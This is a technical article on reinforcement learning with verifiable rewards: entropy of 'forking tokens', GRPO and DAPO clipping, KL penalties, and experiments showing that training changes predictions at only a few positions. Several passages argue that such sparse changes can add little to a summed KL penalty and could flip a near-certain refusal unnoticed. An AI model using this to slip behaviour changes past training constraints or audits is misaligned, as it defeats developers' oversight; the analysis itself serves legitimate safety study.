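# High-entropy forking tokens in reinforcement learning, and how little KL divergence a large change of behaviour can cost

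## How a language model chooses tokens and how reinforcement learning changes the choices

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach many of these models to reason. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. This training barely changes most of the model's next-token choices. The larger changes are concentrated at a small share of positions, many of which had several plausible continuations before training. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) called the tokens at the most uncertain fifth of positions "forking tokens".

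As a safeguard, developers often add a penalty to training that grows as the model moves away from an earlier, trusted version of itself. They measure this change as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over all the positions in a response. If a large change of behaviour can come from changes at a handful of positions, it may add very little to that sum. Such a change could affect safety, for example by altering whether the model refuses a dangerous request.

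At any position, how uncertain a model is, how far training moves its distribution, and how much the choice of token affects the outcome are separate properties. A model can be split evenly between "so" and "thus" when the choice doesn't affect the outcome, or 99.9% certain to open with a refusal when a different opening would change the whole response. Training may move either distribution, or neither.

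### Next-token distributions and entropy

At each position the model takes in the prompt and the text so far and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_{t,j}$ at position $t$ into probabilities:

$$p_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(z_{t,j}/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_{t,k}/T)}$$

A program draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a special end marker. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) set this out formally in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*.

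The number $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged, while a higher temperature flattens them and a lower one sharpens them. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, or odds of 999 to 1. At $T=2$ the odds fall to the square root of 999, about 32 to 1, and the rare token is chosen roughly 3% of the time.

Token entropy puts a number on the model's uncertainty at one position:

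$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j}\,\log p_{t,j}$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A 50/50 choice between two tokens has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. A 99.9/0.1 choice has about 0.008 nats, most of it from the rare token. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is zero.

Entropy is a property of the distribution at a position. Wang and colleagues note that the same word can appear at a high-entropy position in one sentence and a low-entropy position in the next, so "high-entropy token" is shorthand for a token drawn at an uncertain position. Their cut-off for the top fifth, 0.672 nats, is just under the entropy of a fair coin toss, 0.69 nats. Entropy also doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so an even choice between two synonyms has the same entropy as an even choice between two methods of proof.

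### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Earlier reinforcement learning for language models mostly relied on a reward model, a second network trained to score responses as people would. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open methods for training language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant that replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer. The function gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and no reward for a wrong one.

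The Chinese company DeepSeek described a large run of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model wrote 16 responses at temperature 1. On mathematics problems a program compared the final answer with the known solution, and on programming problems it ran the code against test cases. Correct answers and correct formatting earned rewards, but no one graded the reasoning that led to the answer.

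DeepSeek's method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for whatever selects the actions, here the language model. GRPO converts each response's reward $R_i$ into an advantage, which expresses how much better the response did than the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

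If 4 of 16 responses are correct, and correct responses earn 1 and the rest 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the question teaches nothing. (DeepSeek has since simplified the formula: in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, with no division.)

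Every token in a response then receives that response's advantage. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of each token in its context, whether the token is part of the decisive idea or routine algebra, and a negative one pushes down correct steps as well as the mistake. This is crude, but the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the pushes largely cancel for a choice that right and wrong responses share. The same push can also have different effects on different tokens, since a probability that is already 99.9% can hardly rise.

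### Clipping, and what DAPO changes

Generating responses is slow, so developers usually make several updates from one batch of them. After the first update the model is no longer quite the model that wrote the batch. The importance ratio corrects for this at each token:

$$r_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of response $i$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model under training and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version that produced the batch. The further these two drift apart, the higher the off-policy degree of the training, and more updates per batch mean more drift. GRPO gives each token the value

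$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}$$

where $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}$ is the penalty for distance from the trusted version, to which the next part turns. It averages these values over the tokens of each response, then over the $G$ responses in the group, and maximises the expected result:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{mean}_{i}\ \operatorname{mean}_{t}\ L_{i,t}\Big]$$

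The combination of "min" and "clip" determines whether a token contributes to the reward part of the update. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) writes out the cases. A token contributes unless its advantage is positive and its ratio is above $1+\varepsilon$, or its advantage is negative and its ratio is below $1-\varepsilon$.

With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the upper clipping limit restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of two tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. The rare token reaches its limit at 0.012, while the common token's limit is 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability and so never applies. In early runs with standard settings, the ByteDance team saw entropy collapse, with the responses to some questions becoming nearly identical, and they attributed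 this partly to the upper limit on rare tokens. Their method, also named DAPO, keeps $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 for the lower limit and raises it to 0.28 for the upper one.

Clipping limits the speed of change far more than the total change, because the comparison starts afresh with each new batch. A token whose probability rises by the full 20% per batch goes from 1% to 50% in about 22 batches, or about 16 if the limit is 28%. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used about 650 batches. Developers also use very different limits. For the first reinforcement learning stage of R1 itself, *DeepSeek-R1* reports an $\varepsilon$ of 10, which would let a token's probability grow elevenfold before clipping takes effect.

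Unlike GRPO, DAPO also discards questions whose responses are all right or all wrong, and samples more until the batch is full. It scales down the reward of responses that run too long. It also averages the loss over all the tokens in the group at once, so every token has the same weight. GRPO averages within each response first, which gives a token in a 10,000-token response a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response.

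DAPO also drops the KL penalty. The DAPO team argues that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction "is not necessary". The team reports that a model with 32 billion parameters rose from 30 to 50 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its breakdown of the gain lists every change except the removal of the penalty, so the result is poor evidence on whether removing it helped. *DeepSeek-V3.2* does report that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics, while other domains benefit from different penalty strengths.

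### KL divergence and the penalty

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution $p$ departs from another, $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms it is also measured in nats. Its value depends on the order of the distributions. Suppose the starting model gives two tokens probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, and the trained model gives them 50% each. The divergence of the trained model from the starting model is 2.76 nats. In the opposite order it is 0.69 nats, because the formula weights each log-ratio by the first distribution's probabilities, and the starting model hardly ever produces the rare token.

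In reinforcement learning the trained model comes first and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ second. The reference is a frozen copy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The goal, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write it, is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

with $\beta$ setting the price of distance. The penalty is there to keep the model's language fluent, to preserve what it knew and to stop it from exploiting flaws in the reward. Developers have chosen very different prices: $\beta$ was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. The R1 run also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. Over a run of 10,400 steps, that leaves the total distance from the original model without any fixed anchor.

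The KL in this objective compares distributions over whole responses, and no one can list all possible responses. What makes it tractable is a chain rule. The probability of a response is a product over tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models is a sum over tokens, and taking the average gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{seq}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

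*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) states that the sequence-level KL is the expected sum of the token-level KLs over responses generated by the trained model. A position where the two models' predictions differ greatly therefore adds almost nothing to the sequence-level KL if the trained model almost never reaches it.

Common software does not apply exactly this penalty. At each position, GRPO estimates the KL from the one token that the model drew, as $u - 1 - \log u$, where $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for that token. The estimate is correct on average, but its gradient is not. Tang and Munos show that, when the samples come from the current model, following this gradient reduces the token-level divergence with the two models exchanged, which is 0.69 nats instead of 2.76 in the example above. This still pulls the model towards the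 reference, but when there is also a reward, training settles on a different policy from the intended one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the estimate by multiplying it by the importance ratio.

That correction still omits the effect of early choices on which later positions the model visits, which the true gradient of the sequence-level KL includes. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the two gradients. The sequence-level gradient weights each token by the log-ratios of that token and all later ones, while the token-level gradient uses only the token's own log-ratio. So if an early choice leads into text where the two models differ a great deal, a token-level penalty penalizes the later differences but does not penalize the early choice for leading to them.

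It is less clear how much this hurts performance in practice. Shah and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that the versions with a correct gradient did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. GRPO's usual version still trained stably in their tests. I don't expect the choice of estimator to overturn conclusions about where KL accumulates, but it does make a reported $\beta$ a less reliable guide to the real constraint than it appears.

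### The average and the total

Engineers often watch the KL per token during training, which tends to look reassuringly small. But by the chain rule, an average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a response of 10,000 tokens. A typical response from the trained model is then about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) as probable under that model as under the reference model. The same average gives about 1 nat at the 1,024-token limit of *DeepSeekMath*, and about 66 nats at the 65,536 tokens that *DeepSeek-R1* eventually allowed.

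GRPO's objective divides both the reward term and the KL penalty by the length of the response, so for any one response the balance between them depends on the total KL divergence rather than the average per token. In the plain objective, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a total divergence of 10 nats gives a penalty of 0.4 at DeepSeekMath's $\beta$ and 0.01 at R1's.

The average, the total and the penalty don't depend on how the divergence is distributed across tokens. Ten nats over 10,000 tokens could be 0.001 nats at every position, a shift too slight to notice anywhere, or 1 nat at each of ten positions and none at the other 9,990. A single nat is enough to turn an even choice into a near-certainty.

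Which token positions in a response does the training signal affect? If it affects only a few, what can a penalty on the KL divergence summed over every position still prevent?

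## Measurements of where entropy lies and where training changes the model

Measurements of token entropy show where a model is uncertain and whether training changes that. They provide some of the evidence that RLVR leaves most next-token distributions nearly unchanged. Comparing the original and trained models' predictions at every position in the same text provides more direct evidence.

### Where the entropy is

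Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of next-token predictions from Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model produced over a million tokens answering problems from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at temperature 1. At 50.64% of positions, the entropy was below 0.01 nats, which is about the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%. The 20% of positions with the highest entropy were above 0.672 nats, the cut-off for forking tokens.

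The average entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times shows which words fall in each group. Many of the 100 tokens with the highest averages, such as "wait", "however", "unless", "thus", "since" and "because", connect one piece of reasoning to the next. Others, such as "suppose", "assume", "given" and "define", introduce an assumption or a definition. The 100 tokens with the lowest averages are mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Word endings have low entropy because there is usually only one way to finish a long word once the model has written its first half.

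Qwen3-8B had already been trained to reason, so these figures don't show what training changed. To measure that, Wang and colleagues used DAPO to train the base version of Qwen3-14B, which had only learned to predict text. The final model wrote 16 responses to each question in six sets of mathematics problems. The researchers then ran versions of the model saved during training on those responses and marked the 20% of positions where each version was most uncertain.

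| Training step | Top-fifth positions shared with the base model | Shared with the final model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 86.67% |
| 112 | 98.70% | 86.83% |
| 160 | 93.04% | 90.64% |
| 800 | 93.03% | 90.64% |
| 864 | 87.45% | 96.61% |
| 1360 | 86.67% | 100% |

An overlap of 86.67% is high, since two unrelated selections of a fifth of the positions would share about 20%. About 2.7% of all positions dropped out of the top fifth during training, and another 2.7% came in. Most of the drop in overlap happened in two short stretches, between steps 112 and 160 and between steps 800 and 864. The overlap stayed almost constant for the 640 steps between them.

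Wang and colleagues also sorted positions into twenty bands by the base model's entropy and averaged the change in entropy within each band. Entropy rose most where it was already high and barely moved where it was low. In one sentence they describe the fluctuations as shrinking towards the highest percentiles, but this contradicts their own conclusion and is probably a slip. The rise may be specific to DAPO, whose higher upper clipping limit is meant to prevent entropy from collapsing.

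A model's next-token distribution can change while its entropy stays the same. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and training reverses them. The entropy is 0.33 nats before and after, but the KL divergence at that position is 1.76 nats. Researchers therefore have to compare the two distributions directly to detect such a change.

### How far the predictions move

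*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with two trained versions of it, one from DAPO and one from SimpleRL, an openly available project that trains with GRPO. Each trained model wrote 32 responses to every AIME 2024 problem. At each position in a response, the paper compares the next-token distributions of the base model and the trained model given the same preceding text.

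Their measure was Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

Unlike KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in either order. It is 0.21 nats between a 99.9/0.1 choice and a 50/50 choice. It can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. It also stays finite when only one model gives a token zero probability, whereas KL divergence can then be infinite.

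Zero probabilities arose because Meng and colleagues generated text with top-p sampling at 0.7, which keeps the most probable tokens at each position until their probabilities add up to at least 70%, discards the rest and rescales. They calculated the divergence on these shortened distributions, so its value at a single position can be misleading. If the top token's probability rises from 71% to 99.9%, the divergence is zero because only that token is kept in both cases. If it falls from 71% to 69% and there is only one alternative, that alternative is kept too, and the divergence jumps to 0.12 nats. Meng and colleagues repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions, and with top-p at 0.8 and 0.9, and the overall pattern held.

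Over 83% of positions had a divergence near zero under DAPO, and over 98% did under SimpleRL. DAPO has no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain why most of its predictions barely changed. Even so, a response of 5,000 tokens could have up to 850 positions with larger divergences under DAPO and up to 100 under SimpleRL. DAPO also improved the model much more, raising its AIME 2024 score from about 8% to 45%, compared with 26% under SimpleRL.

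The two models learned from different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Meng and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, twice with DAPO, changing only the upper clipping limit. With the limit at 0.2, fewer positions changed than with 0.28, but the most affected ones changed more, so tighter clipping did not make every change smaller.

On average, divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. Meng and colleagues connect the early peak with choosing an approach and the later rise with formatting the answer and stopping. Individual responses were much less orderly, with isolated spikes throughout.

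Running earlier versions of the 7B model over the final version's responses shows how divergence changed during training. It grew throughout, and faster at the 95th and 99th percentiles than at lower ones. The set of high-divergence positions also came to resemble the final set, slowly at first and then sharply near the end. Some of that late convergence is unavoidable, because the last version defines the final set.

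These results give only a loose indication of KL divergence, because the ceiling on JS divergence hides differences that affect a KL penalty. If the trained model is certain of a token to which the base model gave a probability of 1%, the JS divergence is 0.67 nats and the KL divergence is 4.6 nats. If the base model's probability was 0.01%, the JS divergence rises only to 0.69 nats, while the KL divergence doubles to 9.2 nats. A histogram of JS divergence can therefore show how many positions changed, but it doesn't give the total KL divergence that the penalty uses.

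### Whether the changed positions are the uncertain ones

Meng and colleagues found that under SimpleRL, high-divergence positions had high base-model entropy in most cases. Under DAPO, positions with a JS divergence above 0.1 covered a wide range of base-model entropy, so RLVR also changed some predictions that the base model had been confident about. Low-divergence positions mostly had low entropy, but at a noticeable share of them the base model had been uncertain and training changed its prediction little.

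DAPO's higher clipping limit appears to explain part of the difference. In the pair of 7B models, a larger share of the high-divergence positions had low base-model entropy when the limit was 0.28 than when it was 0.2. This fits how clipping works, since a higher limit lets rare tokens gain more probability in an update, and the alternatives to a confident prediction are all rare.

Wang and colleagues also used DAPO, and they concluded that RLVR mainly adjusts high-entropy positions. The teams measured different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Reversing two tokens' probabilities from 90/10 to 10/90 produces a large divergence but leaves entropy unchanged. Wang and colleagues would class that position as low-entropy, because 0.33 nats is about half their cut-off, even though the second token started with a one in ten chance. The teams also trained different base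 models. Still, Meng and colleagues' result shows that "RLVR changes the forking tokens" is not a general law.

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a later paper from the same Alibaba team, supports this reading. In its token-replacement tests, the researchers needed fewer replacements when they chose positions by KL divergence than when they chose them by entropy. They suggest that the changes may not be restricted to high-entropy positions.

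Changes to confident predictions are less common than changes at forking tokens, but they could matter more for safety. DAPO's results on mathematics show that training can change confident predictions, and an audit that examined only forking tokens would skip a near-certain refusal.

### Which tokens gain probability

Even at high-divergence positions, training mostly reorders tokens that the base model already ranked near the top. Meng and colleagues took the trained model's most probable token at each of these positions and looked up its rank in the base model. The token was already the base model's first choice at around 30% of the positions, and it was in the base model's top three at over 80% of them under DAPO and over 90% under SimpleRL.

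A token can rank high and still have a small probability, so Meng and colleagues also checked the probabilities. The base model had given the new top token a probability below 0.01 at only about 5% of high-divergence positions under DAPO, and at almost none under SimpleRL. Since at most 17% of all positions had a non-negligible divergence under DAPO, these cases make up less than 1% of all positions, or at most about 40 in a response of 5,000 tokens. They could still be important, since Meng and colleagues point out that they were more common in the better-performing model.

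Words are a poor guide to where these changes happen. High-divergence positions often held common function words, terms used in reasoning and pieces of equations, while numerals and operators were typical of low-divergence ones. But "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions even though the great majority of its occurrences had low divergence. Finding the changes would require comparing the models in context, because a list of words common at high-divergence positions would mostly flag places where the models differ little.

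Entropy and divergence also don't record whether training made the token on the page more or less likely. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates* therefore uses a signed quantity:

$$\Delta \log p = \log \pi_{\text{RL}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

$\Delta \log p$ is positive when training raised the probability of the token $y_t$ and negative when training lowered it. The researchers calculated it for responses to AIME 2024 problems from three pairs of base and trained models, called ORZ, DAPO and UniReason. In all three pairs, most values of every measure were close to zero. The histograms of entropy and KL divergence looked nearly the same whether the base model or the trained model had written the text. The histograms of $\Delta \log p$ had two distinct tails, with tokens that training had made more likely on one side and tokens it had made less likely on the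 other.

The signed difference is also closer to what a KL penalty measures, because its average over tokens sampled from the trained model equals the token-level KL divergence. It can be negative for a single token, whereas GRPO's estimate of the KL is never negative.

### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

The sparsity may not be specific to reinforcement learning, since any further training might leave most predictions unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses token by token with no reward, provides a comparison.

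Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B for five passes over 42,000 examples from a dataset of DeepSeek-R1 responses. The fine-tuned model differed from the base model at many more positions than the DAPO version did. Its divergence was higher across the whole response, although it also peaked near the start. It more often promoted tokens to which the base model had given a low probability. At the positions that changed, its entropy was much lower than the base model's.

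Supervised fine-tuning also changed the weights more than reinforcement learning did. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of examples and training steps, Meng and colleagues divided the total absolute change in the weights by the combined size of the old and new weights. For Qwen2.5-32B, the ratio was 0.00143 after reinforcement learning and 0.00347 after supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the ratios were 0.00136 and 0.00944.

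*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reached a similar result by a different measure. Huan, Li and colleagues made the UniReason models by training the base version of Qwen3-14B on mathematics with GRPO and, separately, fine-tuning it on correct solutions by Qwen3-32B. They had each trained model write a response, then ran the base model over the same text and recorded how far each token's rank differed between the two. For example, a token that the trained model ranked first and the base model ranked fourth had shifted by three places.

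The average shift in token rank was 0.98 places after reinforcement learning and 10.6 after fine-tuning on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote without its extended "thinking" mode. Because a vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, one token from far down the ranking can outweigh hundreds of small shifts in these averages. On a short puzzle about the weights of imaginary creatures, 15 tokens shifted rank in the reinforcement-learned model's response, including "Now", "define" and "add". In the response of a model fine-tuned on solutions written with thinking, 390 tokens shifted, including repeated uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively". For a request to write a resignation email, the counts were 14 and 158. These are raw counts, so a longer response has more chances for a shift.

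Huan and colleagues also reported KL divergences from the base model. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the divergence was 0.084 after reinforcement learning on mathematics and 0.372 after fine-tuning without thinking. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it was 0.019 and 0.283. Reinforcement learning therefore changed the model less on ordinary instructions than on mathematics, while fine-tuning changed it a good deal on both.

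If these are averages per token in nats, even a small one such as 0.084 adds up to 84 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens. A real training run may therefore produce far more KL divergence than its change in behaviour requires, and the total can be large even if training changes the model at only a small share of positions.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of having a reward. The supervised models trained on another model's text, while the reinforcement-learned models trained on their own responses, which were already probable under their own predictions. This difference may explain part of the contrast. The choice of text also affects the measurement. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the base model may look more uncertain on the fine-tuned model's responses partly because it would rarely have generated them.

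### Other model families and agents

Most of this evidence concerns Qwen models, and much of it comes from researchers at Alibaba, which makes them. Meng and colleagues also tested one model from another family, Mistral-Small-24B, trained with SimpleRL. Its changes were also sparse and concentrated at the start and end of responses. They found sparse changes again in Qwen3-8B, after nearly twice as many training steps as the 7B model had, and in Qwen2.5-32B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The sparsity is therefore probably not a quirk of one model or one competition, but a single Mistral model is still weak evidence about language models in general.

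There is less evidence about agents, which are models that act through tools or in a simulated environment over several turns. An agent's output mixes reasoning with short commands, and only the commands affect the environment. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, counted both kinds of token in the output of Qwen2.5 models on three puzzle games and a simulated shopping site. Before training, commands made up between 2.6% and 15.3% of the tokens.

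He and colleagues then asked whether uncertainty in either part went along with uncertain outcomes. For each task in the puzzle game Sokoban they ran a 3-billion-parameter model several times and recorded how much its reward varied. They compared this with the "energy" of the tokens under a frozen reference model:

$$E_t = -\log\sum_v \exp(z_{t,v})$$

Here $z_{t,v}$ is the logit for token $v$ at position $t$, and they interpret higher energy as greater uncertainty. Average energy in the commands had a rank correlation of 0.537 with the variation in reward, while average energy in the reasoning had essentially none. Energy differs from entropy, however, because adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but leaves the probabilities, and so the entropy, unchanged. The correlation suggests that an agent's commands deserve separate attention, but it is only weak evidence of how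 uncertain the model was when it wrote them.

*AlphaDiana* (2026) measured a closer approximation of entropy, calculated from only the most probable tokens at each position, in agents that used Qwen and Google's Gemma models on difficult mathematics and science questions. It often fell after a tool returned a result, whether the agent's final answer was right or wrong, and some long, incorrect attempts had low entropy throughout. Low entropy therefore did not indicate a correct answer.

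High entropy does not necessarily mark an important decision. *APPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for agents, argues that it may reflect uncertainty about wording that doesn't affect what the agent does next. The method chooses where to try alternative continuations by combining entropy with an estimate of how the choice at each point affects the likelihood of the text that follows.

Neither He and colleagues nor *AlphaDiana* compares agents before and after reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether training changes agents as sparsely as it changes models that solve mathematics problems. This gap is more serious than the shortage of model families, because an agent's wrong command can delete a file or send a message.

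### Why the measurements cannot establish cause

A large change at a position doesn't show that the position helped the model reach a correct answer. All the tokens in a response share one advantage, so training can reinforce a habit that appears in correct responses but didn't help produce them, along with the reasoning that did. Some of the divergence at the end of responses probably reflects formatting, which can affect whether a program accepts an answer without improving the mathematics.

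Small changes in token probabilities might also matter. Thousands of shifts too small to notice in a histogram could together change how often a model reaches the right answer, and so could a single shift of a few percentage points at a pivotal token.

All these comparisons run both models on an existing response. They show that the base model would probably have chosen a different token at some position, but not what it would have written next. It might have recovered a sentence later and reached the same answer, or it might not have recovered at all. To find out, researchers have to replace the token and let the model continue, as Meng and colleagues did in their cross-sampling experiments.

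## Experiments that swap tokens during generation

Cross-sampling generates one response with two models. The primary model generates most of the text, and the other supplies tokens only where their choices differ. If a base model reaches a trained model's accuracy when a few of its tokens are replaced with the trained model's, those replacements are enough to produce the gain.

### How cross-sampling works

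Meng and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO and SimpleRL versions in turn. Their program generates each response as follows:

1. Both models read the prompt and the text so far, and each computes its next-token distribution.
2. If the JS divergence between the two distributions is above a threshold, the program draws the next token from the second model. Otherwise it draws from the primary model.
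3. Once the second model has supplied a set number of tokens, called the budget, the primary model finishes the response alone.

In forward cross-sampling, the base model generates the response, but some tokens are taken from the trained model. Reverse cross-sampling switches the two models' roles. The thresholds for these model pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.1, and responses could be up to 8,000 tokens long.

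Even where the distributions differ, the second model often draws the same token that the primary model would have drawn. Only the other swaps, which Meng and colleagues call effective, change the text. The table gives the average number of effective swaps per response needed to roughly match the second model's accuracy.

| Problems | Primary model | Tokens from | Effective swaps | Effective swaps as share of tokens | All swaps | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
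|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.86% | 75 | 8.23% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 410 | 8.23% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5% | 51 | 25.52% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 258 | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | SimpleRL | 13 | 1.53% | 26 | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | DAPO | 230 | 6.47% | 326 | about 5% | over 33% |
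| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 31 | 4.73% | 53 | 12.71% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 181 | 9.89% | 261 | 32% | under 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, 38 effective swaps raise the base model from 8% to SimpleRL's level, and 29 swaps in the other direction undo the gain. DAPO's larger gain takes 280 swaps to reproduce and 173 to undo. These swaps are a small share of the text, though 280 is still a large number of choices. On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 tokens from SimpleRL did slightly better than SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues suggest that mixing the two models sometimes avoids the trained model's failures, although a gap of one or two points on 30 problems could also be chance.

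As more swaps are allowed, accuracy rises steadily from the first few swaps in the forward direction and falls almost as steadily in the reverse direction. Mistral-Small-24B showed the same pattern in both directions. The gain from training therefore comes from many choices along the response rather than any single one.

Each point on the curves averages over 30 problems with 32 responses to each, so the curves would look smooth even if a single swap decided each response, as long as that swap came at a different place each time. The results do rule out a single decisive choice that all responses share, such as how they open.

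### What the swaps establish

The forward experiments establish sufficiency. Taking the trained model's choices at the tested positions is enough to recover its accuracy, even though the base model writes everything else. With an unlimited budget and a low threshold, this is close to a mathematical certainty. For a version of the rule that switches when token-level KL is above $\varepsilon$, Meng and colleagues prove that

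$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{mix}}\,\|\,P_{\text{second}}) \le \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

where $P_{\text{mix}}$ and $P_{\text{second}}$ are the whole-response distributions of the mixture and the second model, and $N_0$ is the number of tokens left to the primary model. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 nats and the primary model writes 1,000 tokens, the mixture is within 1 nat of the second model. So it isn't surprising that the swaps eventually work. The informative result is how few it took.

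Even fewer swaps might be enough. The program uses its allotted swaps at the earliest positions that pass the threshold, so the experiment doesn't show whether five well-chosen swaps later in the response would achieve as much as 38 early ones. The positions to choose from also aren't fixed, because each swap changes the text that follows and therefore where the models next disagree.

Meng and colleagues ran a control with randomly placed swaps, for DAPO on AIME 2024 in the forward direction. Accuracy rose only slowly as the number of random swaps grew, so placement matters. But this control is lenient, because most random swaps change little or nothing and are still counted. DAPO's predictions are nearly the same as the base model's at the great majority of positions. A stricter control would match the number of effective swaps, or insert some other plausible token at the same high-divergence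 positions. Meng and colleagues report neither of these, nor a random control for SimpleRL or for the reverse direction.

The lack of a control matters more for the reverse swaps. They could lower accuracy by removing what training added, or by introducing unfamiliar tokens that lead the trained model into text it handles badly. On AIME 2025, swapping in 31 base-model tokens brought SimpleRL's accuracy below 4%, while the base model on its own scores 5.3%. Undoing the training can't explain a score below the base model's, although the difference is small.

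Most of the base model's substitutes were plausible in context, and a human reader would often have considered them equivalent to the tokens they replaced. Since accuracy still fell, Meng and colleagues conclude that the models are sensitive to differences that readers would ignore. The experiment measures only the combined effect of the swaps, so it's also possible that a minority of them changed the meaning and caused most of the drop in accuracy.

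### Changing the temperature at uncertain positions

Wang and colleagues intervened on a single model, Qwen3-8B, by changing how randomly it chose tokens. At each position they replaced the temperature with

$$T'_t = \begin{cases} T_{\text{high}} & \text{if } H_t > 0.672 \\ T_{\text{low}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

so that $T_{\text{high}}$ applied to forking tokens and $T_{\text{low}}$ to the rest. They varied one temperature while holding the other at 1, and averaged the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

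Lowering the temperature at forking tokens hurt scores much more than lowering it at other tokens. Raising it at forking tokens gave much better scores than raising it at other tokens, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense. Wang and colleagues conclude that a relatively high temperature works best at forking tokens, because the randomness lets the model branch into different lines of reasoning.

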